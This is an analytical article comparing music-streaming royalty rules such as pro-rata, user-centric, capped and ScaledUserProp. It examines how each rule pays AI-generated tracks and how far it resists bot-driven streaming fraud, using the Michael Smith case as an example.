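Subscribers who listen more than average make this difference larger, and those who listen less make it smaller. With 300 plays, subscriber 4 listens twice as much as the average of 150, so the difference is $7 × 1 × 0.8, or $5.60. With 20 plays, subscriber 4 listens a quarter as much as the average of 80, so the difference is $7 × (−0.75) × 0.8, or −$4.20. Human suppliers as a group therefore do better under a user-centric rule if the subscribers who play AI tracks are mostly heavy listeners, and better under a pro-rata rule if they are mostly light listeners.

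Listening on real services is uneven enough that the choice of rule matters a lot. In Deezer's 2019 data for France, covering about 2.5 million users a month, CNM found that heavy users were 31% of users but directed 69% of royalties under pro-rata. Under user-centric, the royalties directed by the most active tenth of users would fall by an average of 72%, while those directed by the least active tenth would rise by more than 3,000%.

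If AI tracks had listeners only in that most active tenth, a user-centric rule would cut their income to about 28% of the pro-rata amount. The least active tenth of users pay for roughly a tenth of the pool but make only about 0.3% of the plays. If they played only AI tracks and nobody else played any, those tracks would earn about 0.3% of a pro-rata pool but about 10% of a user-centric one, so a tiny share of plays can earn a much larger share of a user-centric pool. This scenario is extremely unlikely, but 0.3% is within the range estimated earlier for AI tracks' share of paid plays on Deezer.

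The available evidence about who plays AI tracks is too limited to show whether those tracks would earn more or less under user-centric than under pro-rata. People who leave music on in the background for hours are almost by definition heavy users, and AI music suits that purpose. CNM found that new age music, which people often use this way, would lose more than 5% of its royalties under user-centric. But many people who join Deezer already have an AI track in their playlists, which suggests that AI listening is spread thinly over many kinds of subscriber. If heavy and light listeners gave AI tracks the same share of their plays, both rules would pay those tracks the same.

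Before changing its payment rule, a platform can check whether user-centric would pay AI tracks more than pro-rata does. It calculates AI tracks' share of all plays, then calculates their share of each subscriber's plays and averages those shares over all subscribers. If the average is higher than the share of all plays, user-centric will pay AI tracks more. The platform should remove fake accounts before calculating either figure, since a bot that plays one AI catalogue all day would look like a subscriber who listens to AI tracks very heavily.

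### Treating plays equally or treating subscribers equally

Which rule is fair is a separate question from who gains. Bergantiños and Moreno-Ternero approach it by listing conditions that a reasonable rule might meet and proving which rules meet them. They apply these conditions to an index of each artist's importance, which determines the artist's share of the pool.

Additivity requires that if a platform calculates the index separately for two groups of users, such as two countries, the results add up to the index for both together. Homogeneity requires that if every user plays Ana twice as often as Ben, Ana's index is twice Ben's. A large family of rules meets both conditions, and in these rules the weight of each user's plays can depend on who the user is and how they listen.

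Adding either of two conditions leaves only one rule in the family. That rule is pro-rata if two users who played an artist equally often must affect that artist's index equally, and user-centric if all users must have the same total effect on the index. No rule in the family can satisfy both conditions. *New methods to compensate artists in music streaming platforms* (Bergantiños and Moreno-Ternero, 2025) proves that the conflict remains even if the homogeneity condition is weakened to require only that an artist nobody plays has an index of zero.

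Mathematics can't settle whether plays or subscribers deserve equal treatment. The case for treating subscribers equally is that they all paid the same, and many people would like their money to go to the music they use. In Kühne Logistics University's *Is music streaming fairly compensated?*, the marketing researcher Sönke Albers objects to pro-rata on these grounds.

The argument for paying the same amount for every play is that the musician did the same work no matter who listened. Under user-centric rules, a play by subscriber 1 is worth 7 cents and a play by subscriber 4 is worth 2.3 cents. If subscriber 4 plays only 20 tracks, each play is worth 35 cents. A musician would have trouble predicting her income from her play count, and couldn't check it without knowing how much else each of her listeners played.

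Bergantiños and Moreno-Ternero favor the user-centric rule, mainly because of two further tests. The first requires that if some users play only a certain group of artists, that group receives at least what those users paid. Subscribers 1, 2 and 3 together pay $21 and play only Ana and Ben, who get $16.80 under the pro-rata rule and $22.40 under the user-centric rule. The second test limits how much one user can change an artist's income, which matters mainly for fraud.

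The test about groups of artists is closely related to whether a group would do better by leaving. In the model, artists who leave take only the users who played nobody else. Bergantiños and Moreno-Ternero acknowledge that this assumption is pessimistic, since a user who gave 99% of their plays to the departing artists would probably follow them too. *Anonymized risk sharing* (2022) derives the user-centric rule differently. It treats what a subscriber listens to at a given moment as an uncertain event and uses play counts to estimate how to share the fee.

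### What happens when artists can respond

*Revenue-Sharing Allocation Strategies for Two-Sided Media Platforms* (Alaei, Makhdoumi and colleagues, 2022) studies a platform that must attract both artists and users. Artists can also sell directly to fans at the price that suits them best, and users can subscribe, buy directly or do both. According to Fuqua School of Business' *How Should Music Streaming Services Pay Artists?*, the researchers expected to prove that pro-rata was unfair to small artists. With a fixed set of artists, pro-rata did hurt niche artists and help superstars.

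The result changed once artists could leave the platform. Suppose one artist is extremely popular with heavy listeners. She may be able to earn a lot by selling to them directly, but under a user-centric rule she can't get more than her share of their subscription fees. A pro-rata rule also gives her some of the light listeners' money, which may be enough to make her stay. If she leaves, some of her fans may cancel, and the remaining artists lose any plays from those fans. Both the platform and the artists can therefore prefer pro-rata, and in some cases the platform couldn't stay profitable under a user-centric rule. A user-centric rule may be better if the most popular artists appeal mainly to light listeners, although pro-rata can still work in some of those cases.

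Alaei and colleagues' argument is weaker when heavy listeners' favourite is an AI catalogue. The platform would still want to keep subscriber 4, whose fee includes $3 for the platform. But under pro-rata, Ana and Ben earn more if subscriber 4 cancels, so the platform and its human suppliers can disagree about whether that listener is worth keeping. The argument holds for human suppliers only if heavy AI listeners also play enough human music.

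Lei (2023), in *Pro-rata vs User-centric in the music streaming industry*, keeps the artists on the platform but lets them decide how good to make their songs. In the simplest version, every subscriber likes a superstar, and a fraction π also likes a specialist. Better songs cost more to make, and people play a song they like in proportion to its quality. If c is the specialist's cost of quality divided by the superstar's, the specialist's share of the pool works out as

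π ÷ (c + π) under pro-rata, and π ÷ (c + 1) under user-centric

Since π is less than 1, the specialist gets more under pro-rata. If half of the subscribers like her and both artists have the same costs, she gets 33% of the pool instead of 25%, and both artists make songs of 78% higher quality. This is because the artists compete more under pro-rata. The specialist can get her own fans to play her more and so win some of the money from subscribers who like only the superstar. Under user-centric, all of that money automatically goes to the superstar.

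Lei's result contradicts the usual view that user-centric rules help niche artists, but it depends on comparing royalties before costs. In the same example, after paying for the extra quality, the specialist keeps 11.1% of the pool under pro-rata and 12.5% under user-centric. Because the pool is fixed, the artists spend more to compete for the same money. Listeners benefit from the better songs, but the specialist is slightly worse off under pro-rata.

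The result also depends on who has the lowest costs. Lei's general claim covers cases where the superstar does, which is a natural assumption about human musicians, but an AI supplier could have far lower costs. If the specialist is an AI catalogue that can produce quality for a tenth of the human superstar's cost, Lei's formulas give it 83% of the pool under pro-rata and 45% under user-centric. The human gets the other 17% under pro-rata and 55% under user-centric. The lowest-paid supplier therefore gets a smaller share under pro-rata, which loses the advantage in fairness that Lei found. "Quality" in this model means anything that makes people play a song more, including convenience as background music.

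These are small models, and Lei notes that the theorems cover only special cases and assume that everyone has the same appetite for music. The models are more useful for finding what a result depends on than for predicting how much anyone would earn.

### Who gained in simulations and in practice

Before CNM's study, companies and industry groups had analysed user-centric payment with their own methods and reached contradictory conclusions. Deezer found it would help lower-ranked artists, niche genres and domestic creators. Spotify found it would favour older and international music over independent labels and French artists. Merlin, which represents independent labels, expected the major labels to gain most.

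CNM tried to resolve this by designing a common method. Deezer ran it on its 2019 data, and the consultancy Deloitte recalculated a sample of the results. Spotify ran its own version, which supported the findings, and supplied data on 100,000 subscribers. The calculation kept every play the same and changed only the rule for dividing revenue.

The ten most popular artists lost 17.2% of their royalties under user-centric payment, an average of several hundred thousand euros each per year. Artists ranked below 10,000th gained 5.2%, or less than €10 a year per artist. Royalties for the groups in between hardly changed. By genre, royalties rose 24% for classical music, 22% for hard rock and 18% for blues, and fell 21% for rap and 19% for hip-hop.

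Each side in the earlier dispute was partly right. Several niche genres gained, as Deezer had said. But royalties for older music rose by 6.6%, those for French-produced music fell by 1.8%, and the five largest distributors' share of royalties rose from 87.8% to 88.5%. User-centric payment is better at moving money between genres than at helping small musicians as a group, who would probably gain disappointingly little.

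Moreau, Wikström and colleagues (2024), in *Alternative payment models in the music streaming market*, analysed 890 million streams by 154,505 users and found that user-centric payment would take money mainly from rap and hip-hop, superstars and new releases. Bergantiños and Moreno-Ternero cite a similar analysis of 427 million streams in France, in which user-centric payment favoured music that people chose for themselves over music from curated playlists. That would reduce payments to AI tracks that get most of their plays from playlists, though the pattern for human music may not carry over.

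Janek Meyn and colleagues surveyed 3,326 people in Germany about their subscriptions and listening, and combined the answers with data from Spotify. Bergantiños and Moreno-Ternero report that the study estimated a shift of nearly €170 million a year at Spotify. According to Universität Hamburg's *A win for hip hop, a bust for classical music* (2022), hip-hop was getting €109 million a year more under pro-rata than it would under user-centric, while rock was getting €66 million less and classical €30 million less. People don't remember their listening perfectly, so these euro amounts are less reliable than those calculated from listening logs, but much the same genres gain and lose under both methods.

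In April 2021, SoundCloud adopted the user-centric rule, which it called fan-powered royalties, for independent artists who earn money directly through its service. A year later it was paying 135,000 artists this way. SoundCloud said independent artists were earning 60% more on average than they would have under pro-rata, as reported in Music Business Worldwide's *135,000 artists are now getting paid through SoundCloud's Fan-Powered Royalties platform* (2022). SoundCloud had estimated that one musician, Vincent, would earn $600 a month instead of $120.

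These figures come from SoundCloud, and the average is hard to interpret. Changing how a pool is divided can't increase its total, so if these artists collectively earned 60% more, either artists outside the scheme earned less or SoundCloud added money. SoundCloud may instead have averaged each artist's percentage change. If one artist goes from $1 to $3 and another from $10 to $8, the average change is +90%, although their combined earnings are still $11. Canadian Music Spotlight's *Is SoundCloud's Experiment with "Fan-Powered Royalties" Working Well for Artists?* reports that half of the 135,000 artists were paid more, which suggests that the other half were not. SoundCloud's examples are a poor guide to what a typical musician would gain.

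SoundCloud shows that a large service can run user-centric payments, but cost is still a reasonable objection, especially for smaller platforms. The two platforms that worked with CNM gave very different estimates of the cost of switching, and rightsholders would also have to pay to check more complicated statements. The major labels told CNM they were open to a better system but wanted reliable evidence first.

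A more basic limit is that the simulations hold behaviour fixed, so they can estimate only who would gain on the day a platform switched. They don't show whether artists would then make different music or leave, whether the platform would change its recommendations, or whether subscribers would listen differently once they knew where their money went. CNM's data also excluded fraudulent streams and predated the surge in AI uploads. AI suppliers can probably respond to a new rule faster than anyone else, because they can produce a different kind of track in an afternoon.

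### Rules in between

A platform could also use a weighted average of the two rules, as Yu proposes, and adjust the weights to suit its ability to detect fraud. An equal mix would pay the synthetic catalogue $8.40 when subscriber 4 is a heavy listener and $3.50 when subscriber 4 is a light one. A platform that mixes the rules gives up some of the benefit of the right rule to limit the harm from picking the wrong one.

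Bergantiños and Moreno-Ternero's family of rules includes one with two thresholds for the number of plays. Users below the lower threshold all count the same, as under the user-centric rule. Between the thresholds, a user's influence grows with the number of plays, and above the upper one it stops growing. Suppose the thresholds are 100 and 200 plays. If subscriber 4 played 300 tracks, subscriber 4 would count twice as much as each of the others, and the synthetic catalogue would get $8.96. With 20 plays, subscriber 4 would count the same as the others, and the catalogue would get $5.60.

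Suppose instead that the platform uses pro-rata but caps each subscriber at 100 plays, scaling down anyone who exceeds that. The heavy version of subscriber 4 then counts for 80 synthetic plays and 20 of Ben's, so the synthetic catalogue gets $5.60, as under user-centric. The light version is below the cap, so the catalogue gets $1.40, as under pro-rata. In both cases, Ana and Ben together get the larger of the amounts they would receive under pro-rata and user-centric.

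The cap achieves this by giving light listeners little influence, which is what critics dislike about pro-rata. If the light listener in the example played Ana instead of the synthetic catalogue, Ana would get too little. A cap is still attractive to a platform that worries about heavy AI listening and knows little about its light listeners.

Another option is to divide each subscriber's fee equally among all the artists that subscriber played, regardless of how often they played each one. Bergantiños and Moreno-Ternero call this the Shapley index, after a method from cooperative game theory that averages what each member adds to a group. The synthetic catalogue would get half of subscriber 4's $7, or $3.50, and playing it all night would earn nothing extra. But because a single play would earn as much as a hundred, AI tracks that many people try once, or leave forgotten in a large playlist,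 could earn a lot.

| Rule | Synthetic catalogue, heavy subscriber 4 | Synthetic catalogue, light subscriber 4 | Ana, heavy subscriber 4 | Ana, light subscriber 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pro-rata | $11.20 | $1.40 | $7.00 | $13.13 |
| User-centric | $5.60 | $5.60 | $10.50 | $10.50 |
| Equal mix of the two | $8.40 | $3.50 | $8.75 | $11.81 |
| Pro-rata with a cap of 100 plays | $5.60 | $1.40 | $10.50 | $13.13 |
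| Equal split among artists played | $3.50 | $3.50 | $10.50 | $10.50 |
| Double weight for human musicians only | $7.00 | $0.72 | $8.75 | $13.46 |

The last row shows, in simplified form, what artist-centric weighting might do. Deezer's artist-centric system, launched in 2023, keeps one pool but changes how much each play counts. Artists with more than 1,000 streams a month from at least 500 listeners get double weight, and so do plays that don't come from algorithmic recommendations. Deezer also treats noise recordings separately from music and limits each user to 1,000 streams. Deezer didn't say exactly how the limit works, so Bergantiños and Moreno-Ternero suggest scaling down all of a heavy user's plays in proportion, as in the capped example.

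If Ana and Ben qualify for double weight and the synthetic catalogue doesn't, the payouts are the same as if AI plays counted at half weight, but the platform doesn't have to identify AI music. A catalogue that spreads its plays over thousands of invented artists would miss the threshold under every name. Many human beginners would also miss it, and an AI act with a real following would qualify.

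The boost for active plays helps less against AI tracks on Deezer than it would on a service that recommends them freely. Deezer doesn't recommend AI tracks, so most plays of them there are active plays, which the boost rewards.

The effects of these systems have been small so far. In *Rethinking Music Streaming Royalties*, Jensen (2024) cites Deezer's estimate that its changes would redistribute 1–2% of revenue, and finds that Spotify's minimum-play threshold redistributes even less. Moreau and colleagues found that artist-centric payments, which were meant to raise professional artists' earnings, wouldn't do so significantly. In *Expectation Meets Reality*, Jensen and Wikström (2025) tested five alternatives on 160,000 French users and found that rules with a clear principle for dividing money generally met their stated goals better than rules meant to help a particular group of artists.

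A threshold can also drive away a small artist's listeners. Bergantiños and Moreno-Ternero imagine an artist with 800 streams, all from two subscribers who play nobody else. Under a threshold of 1,000 streams, the artist earns nothing and may leave the platform, and both subscribers may then leave too. They suggest applying a threshold to each listener instead, so that an artist is paid only by people who play her often.

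Giving more weight to plays that people choose could change payments more. Gierens (2026), in *Weighted Pro-Rata*, says that programmed listening, such as editorial and algorithmic playlists, makes up 40% of Spotify streams. At the extreme, if those plays earned nothing, the remaining 60% would share the whole pool and each would earn 67% more. One of Jensen's options would pay nothing the first time a listener plays a song. AI tracks that people play once out of curiosity would then earn nothing, but so would a new human song that someone tried and didn't return to.

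### What each rule rewards

Pro-rata gives suppliers a strong reason to increase plays by people who already listen a lot. If the heavy version of subscriber 4 played the synthetic catalogue 60 more times, the catalogue's income would rise by $1.53 under pro-rata, from $11.20 to $12.73, but by only 23 cents under user-centric. Music that can stay on for hours while someone works or sleeps is therefore much more profitable under pro-rata.

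Shorter tracks also earn creators more, because a play counts after 30 seconds regardless of the track's length. Jazz, blues and heavy metal songs tend to be longer, so those genres are at a disadvantage. Page and Safir point out in *'User-centric' revisited* that some creators have responded by writing shorter songs and moving the chorus to the beginning. Will Page was Spotify's chief economist at the time.

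Cutting tracks in half costs an AI supplier almost nothing. If the synthetic catalogue did this and subscriber 4 listened for the same amount of time, the catalogue's 240 plays would become 480. Its income would rise to $16.00 under pro-rata but only to $6.22 under user-centric. The user-centric rule limits the gain but doesn't eliminate it, because the extra plays still take a larger share of subscriber 4's fee. Paying by listening time would eliminate the gain under either rule, but it would favour long background recordings. CNM included payment by time in its method but didn't have the data to test it.

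Under user-centric rules, an artist earns more from listeners who play few other artists. Page and Safir used a mathematical model of two artists, without listening data, to work out which services an artist would prefer under each rule. Under pro-rata, she prefers the service where people will play her most, while under user-centric she does better where listeners have less varied tastes, because she shares each fee with fewer others. In line with this, SoundCloud's *How Artists Get Paid From Streaming* advises musicians to find their top listeners and make them more loyal by sending them messages or previews of unreleased tracks.

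This seems a healthier goal for a musician than getting people to leave the music on, and it favours people who can form a relationship with their fans. But a supplier can also get a large share of a person's plays by finding someone who hardly listens to anything. Suppose subscriber 4 uses the service only to fall asleep, and plays one AI-generated soft piano recording ten times a month. Those ten plays would earn 90 cents under pro-rata and the full $7 under user-centric.

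## Making fake listening unprofitable

A supplier who can't attract listeners can pay for accounts himself and use software to play his tracks on them. These accounts cost the same as everyone else's, so the fraud makes money only if the pool pays him more than he spent on them. Under a fraud-proof rule, a fake subscriber never earns its owner more than the subscription costs.

### Michael Smith's bots

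The best-documented case of fake listening is Michael Smith, a musician from Cornelius, North Carolina. The U.S. Department of Justice's indictment, *United States of America v. Michael Smith* (2024), alleges that his scheme ran from 2017 to 2024 on services including Spotify, Apple Music, Amazon Music and YouTube Music. Smith bought email addresses in bulk, paid people to register accounts under invented names, and used cloud computers to stream his songs continuously from those accounts. At times he had as many as 10,000 active accounts. He chose family plans because they cost less per person, and paid with debit cards in dozens of false names.

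In October 2017, Smith emailed himself a breakdown of the business. He had 1,040 bot accounts, each of which could play about 636 songs a day, or one every two and a quarter minutes around the clock. At his estimate of half a cent per play, that came to $99,216 a month, or about $95 per account. WSOC TV's *Cornelius man sentenced to prison for streaming music fraud scheme* (2026) reports that his bots made 80.9 million plays in one month of 2023. At the 2017 rate, that would take about 4,200 accounts.

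Smith's main problem was a shortage of songs. His 1,040 accounts made about 661,000 plays a day. Spread over 100 songs, that is about 6,600 daily plays each, which looks very odd for an unknown musician, but over 200,000 songs it is only about three. Smith told two associates in 2018 that "we need a TON of content with small amounts of Streams". He had already used a music publicist's catalogue and tried selling fake plays to other musicians, but neither gave him enough songs.

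Smith solved this with AI music. In 2019, an AI music company agreed to supply him with 1,000 to 10,000 songs a month for $2,000 or 15% of the streaming revenue, whichever was greater. At the minimum payment, a song cost between 20 cents and $2. Smith gave the files randomly generated titles and artist names, such as "Calm Baseball" and "Camel Edible", and eventually had hundreds of thousands of songs. Bots streamed them, so it didn't matter whether anyone would enjoy them.

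In March 2018, a distributor warned Smith about suspicious plays. That October it said it would remove his releases, and in 2019 a streaming service accused him of fraud. He denied everything and kept going. The Mechanical Licensing Collective, which distributes digital royalties to songwriters in the US, stopped paying him in 2023.

Smith pleaded guilty in March 2026 to conspiracy to commit wire fraud. On 6 October, Judge John G. Koeltl sentenced him to 18 months in prison, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *North Carolina Man Sentenced To 18 Months In Prison* (2026). The indictment alleged that he took more than $10 million, and in a 2024 email he put the total at $12 million since 2019. Help Net Security's *Fake AI songs streamed billions of times, netting fraudster $10 million* reports that he agreed to forfeit $8,091,843.64.

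Cooke (2026), in *Music industry welcomes eighteen month prison sentence for streaming fraudster*, reports that Smith's lawyers said the scheme hadn't really affected any artists or songwriters. That's hard to reconcile with how a pro-rata pool works. Suppose subscriber 4 in the worked example is a bot belonging to the owner of the synthetic catalogue. Ana and Ben together get $4.20 less than they would without the bot's account. The owner pays $10 for the subscription and gets back $11.20. That $1.20 profit comes out of Ana and Ben's loss, and the other $3 goes to the platform as its cut of the bot's fee.

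On a service with millions of musicians, each musician may lose too little to notice, which is perhaps what the lawyers had in mind, but the total loss is the same. The example also shows that a platform can earn more by missing a bot than by catching it, at least until its suppliers find out.

### When a fake account pays for itself

Suppose a large pro-rata platform puts $7 of each $10 fee into the pool, and the average subscriber makes T̄ plays a month. Each play earns $7 ÷ T̄. A bot that plays its owner's tracks B times earns $7 × B ÷ T̄ and costs $10, so it makes a profit when

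B > (10 ÷ 7) × T̄ ≈ 1.43 × T̄

A bot therefore has to play its owner's tracks 43% more than the average subscriber plays all tracks combined. Plays of other people's music may help disguise the bot, but they don't count towards this total.

The formula assumes that one bot hardly changes the value of a play, which is not true on a tiny platform. If the synthetic catalogue's owner adds a bot to subscribers 1, 2 and 3, who make 100 plays each, the bot needs 167 plays to break even instead of 143, because its own plays lower the value of each play.

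Smith's accounts were far above this threshold. At half a cent per play, an account costing $10 a month breaks even at 2,000 plays. His bots played 636 songs a day on each account, so they reached that number in just over three days. His half-cent estimate may have been too high, since $12 million from 4 billion plays is 0.3 cents each. Even at that rate, each account would earn about $57 a month.

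Family plans let a bot break even with fewer plays. If an extra account costs $3 while the average account still puts $7 into the pool, the bot needs only 3/7, or 43%, of the average number of plays. It could make a profit while listening less than half as much as an ordinary subscriber, so a platform that looked only for unusually heavy listeners would miss it.

Under a user-centric rule, a bot account that pays $10 a month can earn its owner at most $7, no matter how much it plays, so the owner loses at least $3. Discounted accounts also lose money if the platform divides only what each account paid. If it instead credited every account with $7 to simplify the accounting, a $3 account could make a profit of $4 a month. Hijacked accounts are profitable under either method because someone else pays the fee.

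### What a fraud-proof rule has to prevent

*Fraud-Proof Revenue Division on Subscription Platforms* (Ghosh, Neoh and colleagues, 2025) uses the Smith case to define several kinds of manipulation and tests which revenue-division rules prevent them. In its model, every user pays the same fee, and the rule's only input is a record of who played what, which doesn't identify fake users or artists.

A rule is fraud-proof if adding any number of fake users never raises the income of any group of artists by more than those users' fees. It's enough to check one fake user at a time, because if adding one is never profitable, adding more can't be either.

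Bribery-proofness covers real accounts. An artist might pay for people's subscriptions in return for control of what they play, as some streaming farms do. A payment rule is bribery-proof if changing what k users play never raises the income of any group of artists by more than k subscription fees. The test covers groups because one person can collect through many artist names. Bribery-proofness differs from fraud-proofness because a fake user brings new money into the pool, while a bribed user only redirects plays. Ghosh and colleagues prove that when the platform keeps a cut, a rule can pass either test and fail the other.

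Sybil-proofness means that an artist's total income doesn't change if she divides her songs among several names and every listener plays them as much as before. The term comes from attacks that use many false identities on a computer network.

The table shows which rules pass. The last two columns give the monthly profit of the synthetic catalogue's owner if subscriber 4 is his bot. In the first of these, the bot still plays Ben the usual 60 times as camouflage. In the second, all 300 of its plays go to the catalogue.

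| Rule | Fraud-proof | Bribery-proof | Sybil-proof | Profit with 240 plays | Profit with 300 plays |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pro-rata | No | No | Yes | $1.20 | $4.00 |
| User-centric | Yes | Yes | Yes | −$4.40 | −$3.00 |
| Equal split among artists played | Yes | Yes | No | −$6.50 | −$3.00 |
| ScaledUserProp | Yes | Yes | Yes | −$2.00 | $0.00 |

User-centric and equal-split rules are fraud-proof because they divide each subscriber's fee separately. A fake subscriber can direct only its own fee, minus the platform's cut. Under pro-rata, it can also direct money that other people paid.

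A platform that keeps pro-rata could try to find the artists who profit from fake accounts and remove them. Ghosh and colleagues measure how suspicious a group of artists is by taking the income the group gained from a set of users and subtracting those users' fees, with the set chosen to make the difference as large as possible. For the synthetic catalogue, the difference is $1.20, which comes from subscriber 4.

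The platform then has to find the most suspicious group of at most k artists. It can't check artists one by one, since a fraudster can spread profit over many names. If it allows groups of any size, it may flag real musicians with devoted fans. Ghosh and colleagues prove that finding this group is NP-hard, so no known method can solve every large case in a reasonable time.

NP-hardness concerns only the worst case, and programs often find good answers to NP-hard problems in practice. Platforms also have payment details, locations and listening times, which the model leaves out. A bigger difficulty is that the measure can't distinguish fraud from enthusiasm, since the synthetic catalogue has a suspicious profit of $1.20 even if subscriber 4 is a real person who loves it.

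### ScaledUserProp

The user-centric rule passes all three tests, but it can pay very different amounts per play. Ghosh and colleagues designed ScaledUserProp to reduce these differences without making fraud profitable. The platform sets a single rate per play, chosen so that total payments equal the pool. A subscriber's plays earn that rate until they have used up the whole subscription fee, including the part the platform would normally keep. Beyond that point, additional plays split the same fee into smaller shares.

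In the worked example, the rate is 6 cents per play. Subscribers 1, 2 and 3 make 100 plays each, so each directs $6. Subscriber 4's 300 plays would direct $18, but the amount is capped at the $10 fee. The total is $28, as required. The synthetic catalogue gets 80% of subscriber 4's $10, or $8.00, while Ana gets $9.00 and Ben $11.00. The platform still keeps $12, but it takes $4 from each of the other subscribers and nothing from subscriber 4.

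This gives the same result as a pro-rata rule with a cap on each subscriber's plays, here at 167 instead of the 100 used earlier, except that the cap is set automatically. If nobody listens more than 1.43 times the average, the cap has no effect and everyone gets their pro-rata payment. So ScaledUserProp starts to limit subscribers at the point where a bot would start to make money.

Light listeners stay below the cap, so the subscriber who falls asleep to one AI piano recording would direct 90 cents to it, the same as under pro-rata, instead of $7. A platform worried about AI tracks with light listeners could prefer ScaledUserProp for this reason alone.

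The safety margin is thin, though. Someone whose bot plays only his own tracks can get back the entire $10 subscription, so he loses only what he spends on computers and false identities. Under user-centric payment, he also loses $3. If a family plan lets him buy the account for less than the fee used in the formula, he makes a profit again. The platform would need to cap the payout from each account at what was actually paid for it.

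Ghosh and colleagues tested the rules on the listening histories of about 583,000 users, covering 439,000 artists and 27 billion plays. For each rule, they compared the pay per play of the 100 best-paid and 100 worst-paid artists with what pro-rata would pay. ScaledUserProp came closest to equal pay per play, especially when the platform kept a larger cut, and the equal split was furthest from it. Most of ScaledUserProp's improvement came from lowering the highest rates, which fell clearly even when artists received more than 90% of revenue. The lowest rates rose only gradually as the platform's cut grew.

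Artists whose listeners rarely used the service earned the highest rates, and artists with very active fans earned the lowest. When Ghosh and colleagues generated listening data at random, with 10,000 users and 1,000 artists, the gaps were much smaller because the simulation didn't give artists such different audiences. The test included no simulated bots, so the proof is the only evidence that ScaledUserProp stops fraud. Equal pay per play is also only one idea of fairness, and pro-rata satisfies it by definition.

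### Why pay per play can't stay nearly equal

Ghosh and colleagues prove that no fraud-proof rule can also guarantee that every artist earns at most twice as much per play as any other. The same is true for any other multiple.

For example, suppose 1,000 subscribers make 100 plays each, and someone buys a $10 subscription for a bot that plays a new fake artist 20,000 times, roughly what one of Smith's accounts could do in a month. The pool is now $7,007. Under the guarantee, each play of the fake artist must earn at least half as much as a play of anyone else. With 20,000 plays against 100,000, the fake artist gets at least a tenth of what the others receive together, or about $637. Under a looser guarantee, the fraud would need more fake plays or a bigger platform to be profitable, but enough of either would always make it profitable.

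A designer therefore has to accept either large differences in pay per play or some external limit on how much a fake account can play. The proof sets no such limit, but a real account can fit only about 86,000 plays of 30 seconds into a month, and a platform can set a much lower limit.

### Splitting a catalogue under the equal-split rule

The equal split, or Shapley index, divides each subscriber's fee equally among the artists that subscriber plays. It is the Shapley value of a game in which a group of artists can claim a subscriber's fee only if the group includes every artist the subscriber plays. If artists join the group one at a time in random order, the last of the subscriber's artists to join gets credit for the whole fee, because the group couldn't claim it before then. Each of those artists is equally likely to be last, so on average they get equal shares.

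A supplier can increase its share by splitting its catalogue among more artist names. Suppose a listener's $7 is divided equally among the artists they play, and they play two human musicians and one synthetic catalogue released under a single name. The catalogue gets 1/3, or $2.33. If its owner divides the same tracks among three names and the listener plays all of them, the synthetic artists get 3/5, or $4.20. The human musicians' combined share falls from $4.67 to $2.80, although the listener is playing the same tracks.

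Releasing music under several artist names doesn't make bots profitable, because a fake account still can't return more than $7. The gain comes from real listeners, which makes it harder to call fraud. Human musicians could do the same, but building an audience for several stage names takes work. Smith invented thousands of artist names with a random generator, and an AI supplier could put fifty such names in one background playlist. A platform using the equal split would need identity checks to find out which names belonged to the same owner.

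### Synthetic tracks that real people play

Fraud-proof rules don't address synthetic tracks that real people play. Ghosh and colleagues deliberately exclude AI-generated content from their analysis and consider only fake and bribed users. If subscriber 4 is a real fan instead of a bot with the same plays, the synthetic catalogue still gets $5.60 under the user-centric rule and $8.00 under ScaledUserProp, but its owner doesn't have to pay the $10.

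A fraud-proof rule could still reduce the number of AI uploads, because much of the listening to AI tracks on Deezer is fake, and people who upload tracks only for bots to play would have little reason to continue. But the remaining AI tracks would have real listeners, and a platform that wanted to pay less for those tracks would need one of the separate rules for AI music.

### Keeping pro-rata and relying on detection

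Yu defends pro-rata by adding a limit on undetected plays. In this model, artists can buy as many fake accounts as they like, but each account can make only a certain number of plays before the platform notices and removes the excess. If c is the cost of a fake account, f is the $7 that each subscription adds to the pool, and d is the smallest artist's share of real plays, every artist does best by staying honest, whatever the others do, as long as undetected plays per account are no more than

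T̄ × [1 + (c − f) ÷ (f × (1 − d))]

For an artist with almost no real plays and no costs beyond the $10 fee, the threshold is again 1.43 times the average. If identity checks added $5 to the cost of each fake account, the threshold would rise to 2.14 times the average. An artist with more real plays also has a higher threshold, because fake plays make her real ones worth less.

If detection is worse than this, some artists cheat, and they are the ones with the fewest real listeners. Yu proves that the total amount of fraud is still limited, since each fake play lowers the value of the next until another account isn't worth buying. The limit on all plays, as a multiple of real plays, is

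(B ÷ T̄ − 1) ÷ ((c − f) ÷ f)

where B is now the number of undetected plays per fake account. If bots can play twice as much as the average subscriber, total plays can reach 2.33 times real plays, or 1.33 fake plays for each real one.

A limit like this can be far too high to protect honest musicians. At half a cent per play, a $7 contribution to the pool implies an average of 1,400 plays a month, while one of Smith's accounts could make about 19,000. With those numbers, Yu's formula allows about 28 fake plays for every real one. At that limit, honest musicians would lose about 90% of their income, even after counting the money that the bots' subscriptions add to the pool. Nothing suggests that real services are anywhere near this point, probably because they catch many bots and most musicians don't want to commit fraud, two conditions that pro-rata payment depends on heavily.

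In Yu's model, fraud can also make payments fairer, in the sense of raising the lowest-earning artist's income, because it moves money from popular artists to unpopular ones. But the artists who gain are the ones running the bots.

Mixing pro-rata with user-centric payment raises the number of plays a bot needs to break even. With equal weights, it needs 1.86 times the average, compared with 1.43 under pro-rata alone. But if bots can reach five times the average undetected, fake listening is unprofitable only if the pro-rata part is at most about 11% of the mix, so the platform might as well use user-centric payment alone.

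A cap on plays is simpler. Under Deezer's limit of 1,000 streams per user, an account earning half a cent per play would bring in at most $5 a month, so Smith would have lost money on every full-price subscription. He could still have profited from family-plan accounts that cost less than $5 each.

### Minimum plays and penalties

Spotify's minimum of 1,000 plays a year per song limits how thinly a fraudster can spread fake plays, but it doesn't stop him from spreading them. Smith's 661,000 daily plays come to about 241 million a year, enough to bring at most 241,000 songs to the threshold if all the plays were on one service. Each song would need an average of fewer than three plays a day, which is unlikely to look suspicious, so a fraudster would only have to avoid using more songs than his bots could support.

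Yu's analysis is more pessimistic. If the threshold is below the number of plays that cheating artists would reach anyway, it changes nothing. If it is slightly higher, they buy more fake plays to qualify. The extra plays cost money and dilute the pool further, so every artist ends up worse off, including the cheaters. Yu treats each track as a separate artist and doesn't analyse very high thresholds. Those might stop the fraud but would also cut off musicians who depend on the income.

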